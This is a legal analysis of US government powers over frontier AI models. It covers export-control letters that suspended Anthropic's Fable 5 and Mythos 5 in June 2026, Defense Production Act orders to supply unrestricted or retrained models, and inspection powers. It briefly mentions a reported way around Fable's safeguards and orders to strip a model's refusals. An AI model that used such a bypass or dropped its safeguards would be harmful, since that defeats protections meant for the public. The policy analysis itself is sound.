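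It is unsettled whether a model's answers fall under the exception. They resemble the listed materials because they consist of text, code and images. But OFAC has long read the exception as covering only material that already exists when the transaction takes place, and a model writes its answer after the customer asks. The weights exist beforehand, but customers of a company like Anthropic never receive them. The case for covering an open-weight model would be stronger, because its users download a finished file.

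Harvard Law Review also argues that a 2019 emergency order on information technology, which Trump issued under IEEPA, is a poor basis for restricting access to American models. The order deals with imports and requires agencies to decide which countries or persons are foreign adversaries, so it doesn't help justify restrictions on users in Canada or Japan.

### Licence letters to one company

Export control law has no Berman Amendment, and it lets officials act faster. Under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security requires licences for goods, software and technology with both military and civilian uses. An export can mean sending such an item out of the country, or releasing technology or source code to a foreign person inside the United States, which lawyers call a "deemed export". Permanent residents do not count as foreign persons.

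The Bureau usually publishes a rule that lists the items it controls. To move quickly, it can instead send a single company an "is informed" letter, which imposes a licence requirement at once, without public comment. S&P Global reported that such letters can also bypass the State, Defense and Energy departments, which review licence applications. The Bureau has sent these letters to chip companies, including Nvidia, for years. Just Security describes them as private notices about specific customers in China that often precede a public rule.

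The department can also issue general rules without advance notice. In November 2026 it issued a rule against reaching restricted American chips through data centres in other countries (Bureau of Industry and Security, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology*, 2026). According to Johnson's *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (2026), the department relied on the 2018 Act to put the rule in place without first asking for comments, but gave companies with pending sales 90 days to obtain licences. The rule concerns chips and servers, so it does not settle whether the department can control access to a model.

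### The June directive

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on Tuesday 9 June 2026. They share one underlying model, but Fable had stronger safeguards. On Friday 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, who wrote that it needed a licence before any export or transfer of either model "to any destination worldwide or to any 'foreign person' wherever located". The requirement would last "until further notice", and he warned of civil and criminal penalties. Bloomberg obtained the letter, and The Straits Times published its report as *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models*.

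The order formally imposed a licence requirement, not a ban, and Lutnick explained how to apply, but Anthropic had no time to do so. Anthropic says the order took effect immediately, not after the 90 minutes that Mondaq's overview mentions, and the company shut both models down that evening.

Lutnick's letter gave no reasons. Anthropic wrote in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), published the same day, that officials had given it only verbal evidence of a narrow way around Fable's safeguards. As the company understood it, someone had asked the model to read a particular codebase and fix its flaws, and other public models could find the same flaws. Anthropic said it would comply, but objected that the standard "would essentially halt all new model deployments" if applied to every developer. It also repeated its view that the government should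 be able to block unsafe models through a fair process set out in a statute.

The administration gave a different account. David Sacks, formerly the White House's lead official on AI, said that a trusted partner of both sides had shown how to bypass the safeguards, and that Anthropic had refused a request to fix the problem or withdraw the model. Rozenshtein (2026) sets out both accounts in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* and notes that the partner was reportedly Amazon, an investor in Anthropic. Kessler, the head of the Bureau, later denied that the decision rested on a phone call and told Congress that it followed the department's own evaluation of the risk. He said that the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, another part of the department, did the technical assessment.

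In a letter on 26 June, Lutnick exempted a list of approved organisations, their foreign employees and Anthropic's foreign employees from the licence requirement for Mythos. He reserved the right to change the list "at any time", according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). Four days later he ended the episode with a second letter withdrawing the controls on both models. In a statement quoted in Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*, he cited the Bureau's evaluation of "the diversion risks now presented" by the models and said officials had worked closely with Anthropic "to analyze and approve Fable 5".

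By then Anthropic had trained a new filter that blocked the reported technique in over 99% of cases but also stopped more harmless coding requests. Anthropic described the filter in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) and promised the government expanded early access to future models with important security capabilities. Lutnick's second letter made the relief depend on such cooperation. He could reimpose the controls if Anthropic broke its commitments or circumstances changed (Sobhan, *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*, 2026).

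### Is access to a model an export?

In the published letter, Lutnick claimed powers under a section of the 2018 Act on emerging technologies essential to national security and a regulation on exports that might reach foreign military intelligence services. Using either one this way raises a problem.

The section on emerging technologies allows interim controls, such as informing a person that it needs a licence, which supports a letter to one company. However, the section applies to technologies that the government has identified through a process that involves several agencies and public comment. Two Democratic and two Republican members of the House asked Lutnick whether he had complied with the Act's requirements on consultation and public notice, in a letter that the Office of Rep. Liccardo (2026) published on 18 June. If he had not, the department would have to argue that an interim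 control can come before the identification. That reading has some practical appeal, since a dangerous capability may appear without warning, but it would let officials skip a step that Congress required.

The military intelligence regulation covers particular countries, including China and Russia. Mayer Brown accepts that Mythos's reported hacking ability gives the department a factual basis to worry about foreign spies, but writes that a worldwide requirement covering every foreign person has no precedent under the rule. A Danish nurse who uses Fable to plan her shifts, for example, has no connection to Chinese military intelligence. Rozenshtein suggests that the department would have to defend such a broad measure as a precaution, arguing that Anthropic's filters could not reliably stop dangerous requests.

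Both powers apply only if someone exports something. When a person in Paris types a question into Fable, the weights stay on servers that Anthropic uses and only the answer is sent to Paris. The Bureau said in opinions published in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that using software remotely is not an export if no technology or source code is transferred. According to Harvard Law Review, the Bureau explained in 2016 that technology is not released merely because someone could access it. In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would extend export controls to remote access. Members would hardly have needed the bill if the department already had that power, but the bill is weak evidence of what Congress meant in 2018.

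The department could answer that a user can extract much of a model's ability without seeing its weights. In "distillation", a rival asks a model huge numbers of questions and trains its own model on the answers. Anthropic has itself accused Chinese companies of doing this. But ordinary software carries a similar risk, because a programmer can, with much work, reconstruct something like a program's source code from the version a computer runs. The rules on deemed exports still cover only source code, so sharing the running program does not count as releasing its source code, even though someone could reverse engineer it.

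Before the letter was public, Rozenshtein raised a narrower argument that some of a model's answers might be exports of technology. The regulations define technology as information needed to develop, produce or use a controlled item, so if Fable gave a foreign user instructions for building a controlled cyberweapon, that answer might qualify. This is a plausible way to control some outputs, but it does not support Lutnick's letter, which named the models but no controlled item that they would help someone make. Most answers, including nearly everything the Danish nurse receives, would fall outside the definition.

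On the statute alone, the department has the weaker case for a blanket ban on remote use. A court would also consider that the Bureau had publicly taken the opposite view for more than a decade. A new interpretation from the department carries less weight than it did before 2024, when the Supreme Court ended judicial deference to agencies' reasonable readings of unclear laws.

### Getting a judge to decide

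Congress closed the developer's usual route to court. Companies normally challenge federal agencies under the Administrative Procedure Act, which lets a judge set aside decisions that are arbitrary or exceed the agency's powers. The 2018 export law exempts the Commerce Department's decisions from that Act's rules on public comment and judicial review. In Export Compliance Daily's *Notice Removing Trade From APA Review Ultimately Subject to Court Review* (2025), a former official thought that a new State Department notice claiming a wide exemption for trade matters would therefore have little immediate effect on export rules. IEEPA contains no comparable exemption, so a developer facing an OFAC ban could get a court hearing more easily.

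A company can still argue that the department violated the Constitution, for instance through a prior restraint on speech, or that it acted entirely outside its powers. Courts rarely accept the second argument, because the challenger must normally show that the agency broke a clear and specific statutory command. Changji Esquel, a Chinese textile company, failed on this ground in 2022 after the department restricted its purchases of American goods over alleged forced labour. The federal appeals court in Washington agreed that the 2018 Act barred ordinary review and found no clear violation. Anthropic's best arguments concern the meaning of "export" and "release", and a judge might find them persuasive but still conclude that the department broke no clear command.

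A company could also ignore the letter and raise the legal argument as a defence if the government seeks a penalty. But a wilful violation of the 2018 Act carries a fine of up to $1 million and, for individuals, up to 20 years in prison, so a general counsel is unlikely to recommend ignoring the letter to a company with millions of foreign customers.

Anthropic did not sue, and Mondaq reports that it chose to cooperate. Its customer Legion LegalTech, an American company with staff in Canada, sued in Washington on 23 June and asked a judge to cancel the directive, according to The Next Web (2026). Legion argued that the department had exceeded its powers under the 2018 Act and IEEPA, according to MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US* (2026). It also argued that the models were informational materials. Legion dropped the case once access returned, and no judge ruled on whether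 the law authorised the directive. Its lawyer Diana Shutzer said that the suit had been about whether an agency could shut off commercial AI "without warning, without evidence, and without process" (Spencer Fane, *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360*).

The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, concludes that officials can pull a model without published criteria, reasons or any recourse for the company. This overstates the law, because companies can still bring constitutional claims, but it is close to accurate as a description of June. The restrictions lasted 18 days, while a lawsuit over the limits of the department's powers would normally take months. A short order can therefore achieve its purpose before any court examines it. Emil Michael, vice chair of a White House task force on AI, has since spoken of export controls as a way to keep AI companies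 in line (Stan, 2026, *Emil Michael says export controls can keep AI labs in line*).

### The release-stop order

A release-stop order denies a model to named classes of users. Whether it is lawful depends on which classes it names and what those users would otherwise receive.

| What the order forbids | Best available authority | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Giving foreign nationals the weights | Export Control Reform Act | The department would need a new rule or a letter, because it dropped the planned listing for weights in 2025 |
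| Letting foreign nationals use the model remotely | Export Control Reform Act | The department's own opinions that remote use is not an export |
| Serving users in a sanctioned country | IEEPA | The exception for informational materials |
| Serving a class of Americans | None of these laws | No export and no foreign interest |

The government's legal case is strongest for weights. A file that lets its holder run the model is the technology itself, as Rozenshtein argues, and sending it abroad is plainly an export. The control would also cover the developer's foreign engineers who handle the weights. It would do the most harm there, because some of them may be the people best able to repair the safeguards that worried officials. The case is weaker for weights that a company has already published, because export rules generally exclude technology and software that anyone can obtain freely.

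Remote use is a much closer question. Under Jackson's procedure, a judge would have to decide whether a statute that clearly covers exports also covers remote use. If it does, the order has the full support of Congress. If it does not, the president could rely on his own powers over national security, but *Youngstown* makes that a weak argument for controlling a company's ordinary business at home. A court that reached the issue would probably reject a worldwide ban on remote use. It might well uphold a narrower order that named users linked to a foreign military, because the regulation Lutnick cited was written for that risk, though the department would still have to show that those users received controlled technology.

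An order against a class of Americans, such as small businesses or independent security researchers, would need a new statute or some authority outside export and emergency law. The phrase "transfer (in-country)" in Lutnick's letter does not supply that authority, because it refers to a change of user or use within a foreign country. The government can still reach Americans indirectly, as it did in June, by restricting foreigners' use of a service whose operator cannot tell them from Americans. Anthropic has since changed its privacy policy to say that it may collect users' citizenship and nationality. If it can identify its foreign users, a later, similar order would leave its American users connected, and the department could better answer the charge that it had used an export law to close a domestic service.

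## Compelled supply under the Defense Production Act

The Defense Production Act (DPA) lets the president make an American company supply something to the government, whereas export and emergency laws let officials keep a model away from certain users. Congress passed the Act in September 1950, soon after the Korean War began, with an expiry date that later Congresses have repeatedly extended. Brown and Else (2013), in *The Defense Production Act of 1950*, counted more than 50 renewals. The Act explicitly authorises compulsion, so under Justice Jackson's scheme a president who stays within its terms has the full support of Congress. A developer that wants to resist has to argue about what those terms cover.

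### What the president can order

The compulsory powers are in Title I, mainly in one section, 50 U.S.C. 4511. The U.S. Code's *Priority in contracts and orders* (2018) allows the president to require that contracts he considers "necessary or appropriate to promote the national defense" take priority over all others. An agency puts a rating on its order, and the supplier must fill that order before any unrated work. Agencies issued more than 2.5 million rated contracts and orders between the 2018 and 2024 fiscal years, according to a government audit cited in Haynes Boone's *Defense Production Act Lapse*. Contractors pass the rating on to their own suppliers, so an AI developer might receive a rated order from an aircraft maker as well as from the Pentagon. The developer would then have to run the military's requests first when its chips are busy. Rozenshtein treats the power to prioritise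 contracts as well established.

Because a supplier could otherwise decline a priority order, the section also lets the president require "acceptance and performance" by anyone "he finds to be capable" of filling it. The section excludes contracts of employment, so the government cannot make an engineer stay at a company to work on its order.

The section also lets the president allocate materials, services and facilities in whatever way, to whatever extent and on whatever conditions he thinks the national defence requires. During the Korean War, officials used this power to divide aluminium and copper between military and civilian producers. James Baker, a former chief judge of the federal court that hears military appeals, found that the government has hardly used it since. In a passage that Rozenshtein quotes, he described the allocation wording as the sort that executive-branch lawyers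 "sneak into legislation when no one is watching". Congress added "services" in 1991, so the power probably covers a model that customers use over the internet.

Congress narrowed Title I in June 1953, as the Korean War was ending. It kept priorities and allocations for defence production but largely ended their use in the civilian market. To control "the general distribution of any material in the civilian market", the president must now find that the material is scarce, critical and essential to national defence, and that the government cannot otherwise meet its defence needs without disrupting the normal market badly enough to cause appreciable hardship. The Congressional Research Service's *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (2026) describes these findings as a condition for any use of Title I, but the statute requires them only for control of the civilian market, so an order to supply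 the Pentagon alone would not need them.

The required findings matter for an order to stop releasing a model to a class of Americans, because export and emergency law offer no authority for one. An official might try the allocation power instead, but would struggle to show that a model is scarce, since a developer can serve one more customer from the same weights. The chips that run the model can be scarce, so a president could more plausibly make the findings about data-centre capacity. The government might also argue that the findings are required only for a "material" and that access to a model is a service. That reading would leave officials freer to control civilian services than civilian goods, which is odd for a limit that Congress adopted to get the government out of civilian markets.

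### When a supplier may refuse

Under a Commerce Department regulation, 15 C.F.R. 700.13, a company must accept every rated order and may not discriminate against one, for example by charging more (Code of Federal Regulations, *Acceptance and rejection of rated orders*, 2003). But the regulation lets a supplier reject an order on any of five grounds, which are listed by FEMA, the federal disaster agency, and in the Code of Federal Regulations (2019).

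| A supplier may refuse if | Use to an AI developer |
|---|---|
| The buyer will not meet its regular terms of sale or payment | Could cover usage restrictions, if they count as regular terms |
| It does not supply the item or perform the service | Could cover a model without restrictions, or a retrained one |
| It makes the item only for its own use and has filled no orders for it in two years | Could cover private weights and internal test versions |
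| The buyer, other than the US government, makes the item itself | None against the Pentagon, but some against a contractor with its own models |
| Accepting would break another Commerce order under the Act | Little |

A company that relies on these grounds must treat its customers alike. The grounds apply "unless otherwise directed by Commerce", so the department can remove them in a particular case. A 2012 executive order gives the Commerce Secretary the Title I powers over most goods and services, and the Pentagon issues its rated orders under authority from Commerce. A Defense Secretary who wanted to remove a developer's grounds for refusal would therefore need help from the Commerce Secretary or the president. Commerce can withdraw only the defences it created and cannot add to what Congress authorised, so the developer could still argue that Title I never covered the order.

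Allocation orders have their own rules, listed separately by the legal database Counsel Stack, which include a duty to accept and give a recipient less room to refuse. But under the same rules, the government's policy is to allocate only when priority orders cannot secure enough supply for defence, or when relying on them would cause severe and prolonged disruption to the ordinary economy. That policy will matter for the unrestricted-use order because the Pentagon never complained that it could not get enough of Anthropic's model.

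Wilfully disobeying a Title I order is a crime with a maximum penalty of a $10,000 fine and a year in prison, compared with $1 million and 20 years under the export law. A developer would have more reason to fear an injunction, because the government can ask a judge to enforce the order, and a company that defies the judge risks contempt of court.

The Act also protects companies that obey. Under 50 U.S.C. 4557 nobody is liable for damages or penalties "resulting directly or indirectly from compliance" with an order, even if a court later finds the order invalid. As Haynes Boone explains, a contractor can therefore put government work first without exposing itself to claims from commercial customers whose orders it delays. But the Act does not require the government to reimburse a company that settles such claims. The government used rated orders to buy Agent Orange, a herbicide it sprayed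 in Vietnam. Veterans sued the manufacturers, which settled for $180 million, and two of them asked the government to reimburse their share. In Hercules v. United States (1996) the Supreme Court rejected their request, holding that the Act gives companies a defence against claims but does not oblige the government to cover their costs. A developer that supplied an unrestricted model under orders would have the same defence if someone sued over the military's use of it, but would probably have to pay for any settlement itself.

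### The power to requisition

Under Title II of the 1950 Act, the president could originally take property as well as direct supply. The government had to need the property urgently for defence, and the president had to exhaust other ways of getting it and pay just compensation. The Act's full title, as shown in the U.S. Government Publishing Office's *Defense Production Act of 1950*, still includes "the requisitioning" of materials and facilities. Title II was one of the laws that Truman bypassed when he seized the steel mills, and his lawyers told the Supreme Court that its procedure was too cumbersome for the crisis. Congress let Title II expire on 30 June 1953, according to the notes to the U.S. Code's *Termination of chapter*, and repealed the expired text in 2009.

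An official who wants to seize a model therefore cannot cite a DPA requisition power, because the Act no longer contains one. He might instead try to use Title I to place a compulsory rated order for a copy of the weights and pay for it. A developer that sells only access would have good grounds to refuse, because it could describe its weights as an item it makes for its own use. A developer that had recently sold copies would lose much of this defence, because the two-year rule requires it to accept rated orders up to the quantity or share it sold. One that publishes its weights would have little need for the defence, because the government could download them.

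If Commerce removed the regulatory defences, the argument would turn to the statute, and the better reading favours the developer. Government lawyers could describe the order as a compelled sale, since the developer keeps its own copy and gets paid. They could add that the Act defines "materials" to include products of all kinds and some technical information. But in 1950 Congress put requisition in a separate title with its own conditions, which would have been unnecessary if the power to allocate materials already let the president acquire them. Congress later let the requisition title lapse and kept allocation, so a court would be reluctant to read a requisition power into the allocation power.

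The Selective Service Act of 1948, which Justice Black also mentioned in the steel case, still lets the president place compulsory orders for articles that Congress has authorised the government to buy exclusively for military or nuclear use, and take possession of the plant of a company that refuses. Its drafters had factories and mines in mind. A court would have to decide whether a data centre counts as a plant and whether a model that millions of civilians use counts as such an article. The government would have to pay for whatever it took.

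### The February 2026 threat

The Pentagon originally agreed to Anthropic's usage restrictions. In January 2026, however, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth issued an AI strategy memorandum that told the department to put "any lawful use" language into all its AI contracts within 180 days. On Tuesday 24 February, he met Anthropic's CEO, Dario Amodei, and gave the company until Friday to accept the Pentagon's terms. He warned that if it refused, the government could use the DPA to compel it to provide its technology.

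Hegseth did not say which part of the Act he meant, but Rozenshtein thinks it was Title I. The Biden administration had used only the Act's information-gathering powers on AI companies. That precedent makes it harder for Anthropic to claim that the Act does not apply to AI at all, but it does little more for the government, because requiring a company to report on a model is very different from requiring it to supply one.

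Anthropic did not give way. The department designated it a supply chain risk instead of issuing an order under the Act, so no court has ruled on whether Title I could have done what Hegseth wanted. Rozenshtein points out that the two measures rest on opposite premises, because the department can hardly call a supplier a danger to its systems while claiming that it needs the supplier's product to defend the country. The inconsistency alone would not defeat a DPA order, since the Act lets the president decide what national defence requires and judges seldom second-guess him on that.

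### Supplying the model without its restrictions

Rozenshtein, drawing on Baker, tests the unrestricted-use order by asking whether the government wants an existing product or a new one. The Act clearly lets the president redirect goods that a company already sells, but it is much less clear that he can make the company produce something else.

Charlie Bullock, a lawyer who has previously examined how the DPA applies to AI systems, thinks neither side's argument on the unrestricted-use order is "a slam dunk". The government would argue that the order changes only the contract, not the model's weights or capabilities, and that Anthropic could delete the disputed clauses in a minute. Anthropic would answer that the restrictions are part of the service and that it offers nobody a version without them.

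Lifting a contractual restriction sometimes leaves the product unchanged and sometimes creates a different one. A van-hire firm that drops its ban on off-road driving still hires out the same van, but an insurer that drops an exclusion sells a different policy, because a policy consists of its terms. Model access resembles van hire in that the restrictions do not alter what the model can do. But a hire firm hands over the van, while a developer that runs the model on its own servers performs the service with each request. If the developer lifted its restriction on surveillance, it would be doing surveillance work itself. Its argument that the government is demanding a different service is therefore weaker where the model runs inside a government environment and the company has little part in its daily use.

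A developer can also undermine its case by giving some customers looser terms, or by selling selected partners a version with weaker safeguards, as Anthropic did with Mythos. The government could then say that it wants something the company already supplies. It could also answer the defence about regular terms of sale by pointing out that the company's terms vary from customer to customer. In Anthropic's case, the Pentagon could add that it had negotiated the restrictions itself and was only asking to renegotiate them.

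One of the government's two routes under the statute is to demand priority for its orders. The president may require a company to accept an order "for the purpose of assuring such priority", which suggests that Congress wanted to stop suppliers from evading priority orders and did not intend to let the buyer dictate the contract's terms. The government would reply that the only test in the text is whether the company is "capable" of performing, and Anthropic plainly is. Commerce could also withdraw suppliers' right to reject an order over terms of sale.

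The government has a stronger textual argument under the allocation power. The president may allocate services "upon such conditions" as he thinks appropriate, which could include a condition that the service come without usage restrictions. Rozenshtein thinks the breadth of this language arguably tilts the dispute in the government's favour. Anthropic's best answer is that allocating means dividing a limited supply among people who want it, whereas the military already had as much of the model as it could use and objected to the terms. The Commerce Department's own policy of allocating only when supply falls short supports this reading. An agency normally has to follow its own rules until it changes them, and Title I requires it to make these rules through notice and public comment. The department could seek an emergency exception to that process, but skipping it would give the company another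 ground for suing.

On balance, the government would have the stronger statutory argument if it changed the rules before using the allocation power, and against a developer with varied terms it might not even need to change them. Issuing an order in three days, as Hegseth threatened, would have been much riskier. The major questions doctrine helps a developer less here than against an export order, because Congress undoubtedly meant the DPA to let presidents compel companies. The doctrine would help more if the president claimed that his power over "conditions" let him rewrite the terms of any service in the economy.

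A developer may also restrict use through filters, separate from both the contract and the model's weights, that read each request and block dangerous ones. Anthropic added such a filter to Fable in June. An order to drop only the contractual ban might achieve little, because the filters would still block requests. An order to switch off the filters would change how the service works without changing the model. The government would argue that this only changes a setting, while the developer would argue that it creates a different product. The developer would have a fair case if it had never served any customer without the filters. But if it already turns them off for some customers, a judge will probably side with the government.

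### Training the refusals away

The developer's lawyers could much more easily show that the retraining order demands a new product, because retraining changes the weights. The government would then need Title I to cover goods and services that a company does not normally supply.

FEMA and the Department of Homeland Security have taken the view that the Defense Production Act lets the government force companies to accept contracts for products outside their usual business. Baker disagrees. He writes that if Congress had wanted that result, it "ought to be clearly stated in the law", and it is not. The Commerce regulation gives Baker some support, since by default a supplier may reject an order for an item it does not supply. But Commerce reserved the right to direct otherwise, so it evidently thought it had that power, which gives the agencies' view a little support.

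The best-known precedent is from March 2020, when President Trump invoked the Act during the coronavirus pandemic to make General Motors accept government orders for ventilators. General Motors had never sold ventilators, but it was already preparing to build them with Ventec, a small company that did, and it took the contract without going to court. The episode shows how a president may use Title I in an emergency, but not whether the government could compel a company that objects.

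The government could also argue from the Act's definitions. The Act defines "services" to include work on the "development" of a critical technology item, and it lets the president designate technologies as critical. Trump could designate frontier AI, call a military version of Claude a critical technology item, and describe retraining as a service that he may allocate. Rozenshtein raises the argument about development but doubts that courts would accept it. The definition determines what counts as a service once an order is valid, but it does not establish that a company must perform a service it offers to no one. A developer that sells customised training would have a harder time resisting an order because it already performs a similar service, though it could answer that its customisation never removes a model's safeguards.

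The Act's definitions favour the government, but its structure favours the developer more. Its statement of policy lists "the development of domestic productive capacity" separately from the diversion of existing materials and facilities from ordinary use, among the measures that defence may require. Title I covers diversion, while Title III offers companies loans, loan guarantees, purchase commitments and subsidies to create new capacity. Congress expected the government to use Title III to get products that do not exist yet. A president who wants a military model that no company makes can pay a company to build one, and several would probably compete for the contract.

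Developers often already have a "helpful-only" version of a model, without the usual refusals, which blurs the line between existing and new products. The government might withdraw the retraining order and ask for that version instead. The developer would then rely on the own-use rule, since it keeps the version for internal tests and has not sold it. Lending the model to outside evaluators should not count as a sale, though a careful company would say so in its agreements with them. If Commerce overrode the own-use rule, the developer's argument would be weaker than against retraining, because the government would no longer be asking it to make anything. Staff told to hand over the version might still refuse or resign, and Title I gives the president no power over their employment contracts.

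Under 50 U.S.C. 4514, officials may not use Title I of the Act to make a private person assist with chemical or biological warfare capabilities unless the president or a cabinet-level official personally authorises it. An order to remove all of a model's refusals, including refusals to help with biological weapons, might well need that approval, but an order limited to refusals about targeting or surveillance would not.

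A court would probably reject the retraining order on the statute alone. Rozenshtein compares the order with the FBI's attempt to make Apple write software to unlock iPhones, but grants that the DPA gives the government firmer footing than the older law the FBI relied on, because the DPA openly authorises compulsion. A judge who doubted that the DPA covers the order would also have a reason to read it narrowly, since a broad reading would raise the unsettled free-speech question about training choices. Judges generally prefer an interpretation that avoids such questions when the text allows one.

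If the government issued either order, Bullock expects that the developer would comply under protest and immediately ask for a temporary restraining order, which a court can grant within days. The DPA does not contain the export law's exemption from ordinary judicial review, so the company could argue that officials had misread the statute and would not have to show a clear violation. If the developer had already delivered a retrained model to a government environment and later won, a judge could order the agency to delete the copy, but nobody could undo what the military had already done with it. A developer therefore has more reason to go to court before complying with the retraining order than before dropping a contract clause, which it can restore.

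### Whether the Act is still in force

Most of the DPA lapsed on 30 September 2025. Congress later revived it until 30 September 2026, then extended it to 11 December 2026 in the law that kept the government funded after September. Summaries of that law do not list the extension, but the text in the Congressional Record (2026) for 1 September contains a section that changes the expiry date. The bill became law the next day as Public Law 119-103, and the U.S. Government Publishing Office lists the DPA as amended through that law. On 22 October Trump used the Act's financial powers to support oil production, according to Reuters' *Trump invokes Cold War-era Defense Production Act for oil production, refining*. Those powers have the same expiry date as Title I, so he was relying on the extension.

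Title I expires on 11 December unless Congress acts again. In late October, The Legal 500's *Beyond The Midterms* (2026) expected either a large year-end package or another short extension for the laws that expire that day. Developers would be unwise to count on a lapse. If Title I did lapse, agencies could not issue new rated contracts or add ratings to existing ones, as Haynes Boone explained after the 2025 lapse, and a new unrestricted-use order issued on 12 December would have no basis in Title I.

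If the Act lapsed, a developer would still be bound by contracts it had already signed, because 50 U.S.C. 4564 lets the government carry out any contract or "other obligation entered into" before the Act expired. Haynes Boone thinks that agencies can arguably keep placing rated orders under a framework contract that was itself rated, so a developer with such a contract might still receive them. It is less clear whether the government could enforce an order that a developer had never accepted. The government would argue that the order was an existing obligation, and the developer would argue that it had not "entered into" an order it was fighting in court.

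Several parts of the Act never expire: companies' protection from liability for past compliance, the restriction on chemical and biological work, the rules for voluntary agreements between companies and the government, and the committee that reviews foreign takeovers. A separate 1975 law also preserves the president's power to allocate supplies that help maximise domestic energy. He can use it only after finding that the supplies are scarce and that energy production or conservation cannot reasonably be achieved without the order. It is hard to see how he could use this power to demand a model, although it might cover a dispute over electrical equipment for data centres.

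### The bill to narrow Title I

Members of the House introduced a reform bill, H.R. 7688, on 25 February 2026, the day after Hegseth's meeting with Amodei. The House Committee on Financial Services approved it in April by 41 votes to none. It would extend the Act to 30 September 2031 and limit the president's use of Title I to addressing national emergencies he has declared, declared natural disasters and public health emergencies. The Congressional Research Service notes that this could restrict presidents, who can now invoke Title I whenever they think national defence requires it. By mid-August nobody had introduced a companion bill in the Senate.

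If the bill had been law in February, Hegseth could not have relied on the Pentagon's ordinary need for software. Trump would first have had to declare an emergency or point to one that a usage restriction made worse. That is a low hurdle for a president who treated trade deficits as an emergency when he imposed his tariffs. Courts rarely question whether an emergency exists. They might be more willing to ask whether an order to Anthropic would "address" it, so a developer would do better to focus its challenge on that question.

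According to the Congressional Research Service, the bill's changes to Title I concern when a president may act and which officials coordinate the orders. They do not address Baker's question of whether a company must make a product it does not sell, or the president's freedom to attach conditions to an allocation. A declared emergency would therefore leave the arguments over both orders largely unchanged. Congress could settle them by adding a sentence that limits Title I to goods and services the supplier already offers, on terms it already accepts from other customers. Democrats will control both chambers from January and have promised close scrutiny of Pentagon contracting, according to The Legal 500's *The 2026 Midterms And The National Security Outlook* (2026), so the renewal after the one due in December may be a better time to add that limit.

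## Orders to open models and records to inspection

A government can learn what a model can do without making the developer supply the model under contract. Officials can demand the company's records, question its staff or test the model. US agencies demand business records every day, and judges nearly always uphold these demands. Judges have much less experience with orders that let officials operate an unreleased product, as an order to open a model for testing would.

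### Subpoenas and searches

The Fourth Amendment forbids unreasonable searches and seizures, and allows a judge to issue a warrant only on probable cause. It protects companies as well as people, though less strongly. Police usually need a warrant to search a company's files without its consent. An agency does not need a warrant to demand the files in writing through an administrative subpoena, because the company's own staff collect the documents and the company can object before handing anything over.

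In Oklahoma Press Publishing Co. v. Walling (1946), newspaper publishers had refused to give federal labour officials records that would show whether they were obeying the wage laws. The Supreme Court held that the officials' demand was not a search in the ordinary sense and that they did not need evidence of a violation before making it.

Courts still judge an agency's demand for information by the test that Justice Jackson set out in the U.S. Supreme Court's *United States v. Morton Salt Co.* (1950). The agency must have authority to make the inquiry, the demand must not be too indefinite, and the information must be reasonably relevant. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices unfair and deceptive business practices, had ordered salt producers to stop certain pricing practices, and in 1947 it demanded detailed reports to check that they were complying. Morton Salt and another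 producer refused. The FTC had no evidence against them, and they called the demand a "fishing expedition". Jackson was willing to assume that it was one but still ruled for the FTC, since an agency that enforces a law may investigate "just because it wants assurance" that companies are obeying it.

Both AI developers and the government could use the ruling. The Court did not object to the Commission using its power in a new way, because agencies do not lose powers by leaving them unused. But it warned that a power to demand reports does not cover things that nobody would reasonably call a report. It also expected a company to ask the agency for better terms before arguing in court that a demand was excessive.

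Los Angeles required hotels to record details about their guests, keep the records for 90 days and show them to any police officer who asked, even without a subpoena. An owner who refused could be jailed for up to six months. In *City of Los Angeles, California v. Patel et al* (2015), five U.S. Supreme Court justices struck down the inspection rule because it punished owners without first letting them take an objection to a neutral decision-maker. In *An "opportunity for precompliance review" is constitutionally required*, Little reads the ruling as covering most government inspection programmes.

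An official therefore could not open a developer's servers with a letter that took effect at once, like the one Commerce Secretary Lutnick used in June to cut off a developer's foreign users. But the city needed to hold a hearing only when an owner objected, and officers could issue subpoenas on the spot without probable cause. A developer that gets its hearing will usually lose if the demand passes Jackson's test, so the right to review mostly gives it time and a chance to narrow the demand. A company also cannot refuse because its records would incriminate it, since the privilege against self-incrimination belongs to individuals, such as an executive whom an agency calls to testify.

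### Closely regulated industries

Inspectors need neither a warrant nor a hearing to inspect businesses in a few trades. The leading case is New York v. Burger (1987), in which police inspected a Brooklyn junkyard under a state law meant to catch dealers in stolen cars. The Supreme Court upheld the inspection and set three conditions for similar ones. The government must have a substantial interest in regulating the trade, and inspections without a warrant must be necessary for the regulation to work. The statute must also substitute for a warrant by warning owners to expect inspections and limiting when, where and how far inspectors may look.

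In *Patel* the justices counted only four closely regulated industries. Constitutional Law Reporter's *City of Los Angeles v. Patel* lists them as firearms dealing, liquor sales, mining and automobile junkyards. The justices refused to add hotels because they found that running a hotel posed no comparable danger to the public and that most of the rules hotels followed also applied to many other businesses.

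The case for adding frontier AI starts with the danger it poses. *Kicking the Tires* (Ball and Frazier, 2026) reports that the UK's AI Security Institute found Anthropic's Mythos could, with some reliability, carry out a 32-step attack on a corporate network that would take a person 20 hours. That is a more obvious public risk than a junkyard poses. Surprise inspections might also be necessary, because a developer can replace a model or delete its logs in minutes.

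The case against treating frontier AI as a closely regulated industry is stronger for now. Liquor and firearms dealers work under detailed licensing laws, so anyone who enters those trades knows that inspectors may come. The federal government has no such law for AI, though Congress could pass one. A bill called FRONTIER would impose transparency duties, independent audits and incident reporting, according to the forum post *Congress moves at tech pace*. That might not be enough, since audits and reports do not put inspectors on the premises. A judge who accepted that frontier AI is closely regulated would still look for a statute with limits on the inspectors, because the exception lets officials inspect without a warrant but not without legal authority.

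*Patel* was decided 5–4, and Justices Kennedy, Ginsburg and Breyer, who were in the majority, have since left the Court. The Court may therefore add to the four industries it has recognised as closely regulated.

### The Defense Production Act's information power

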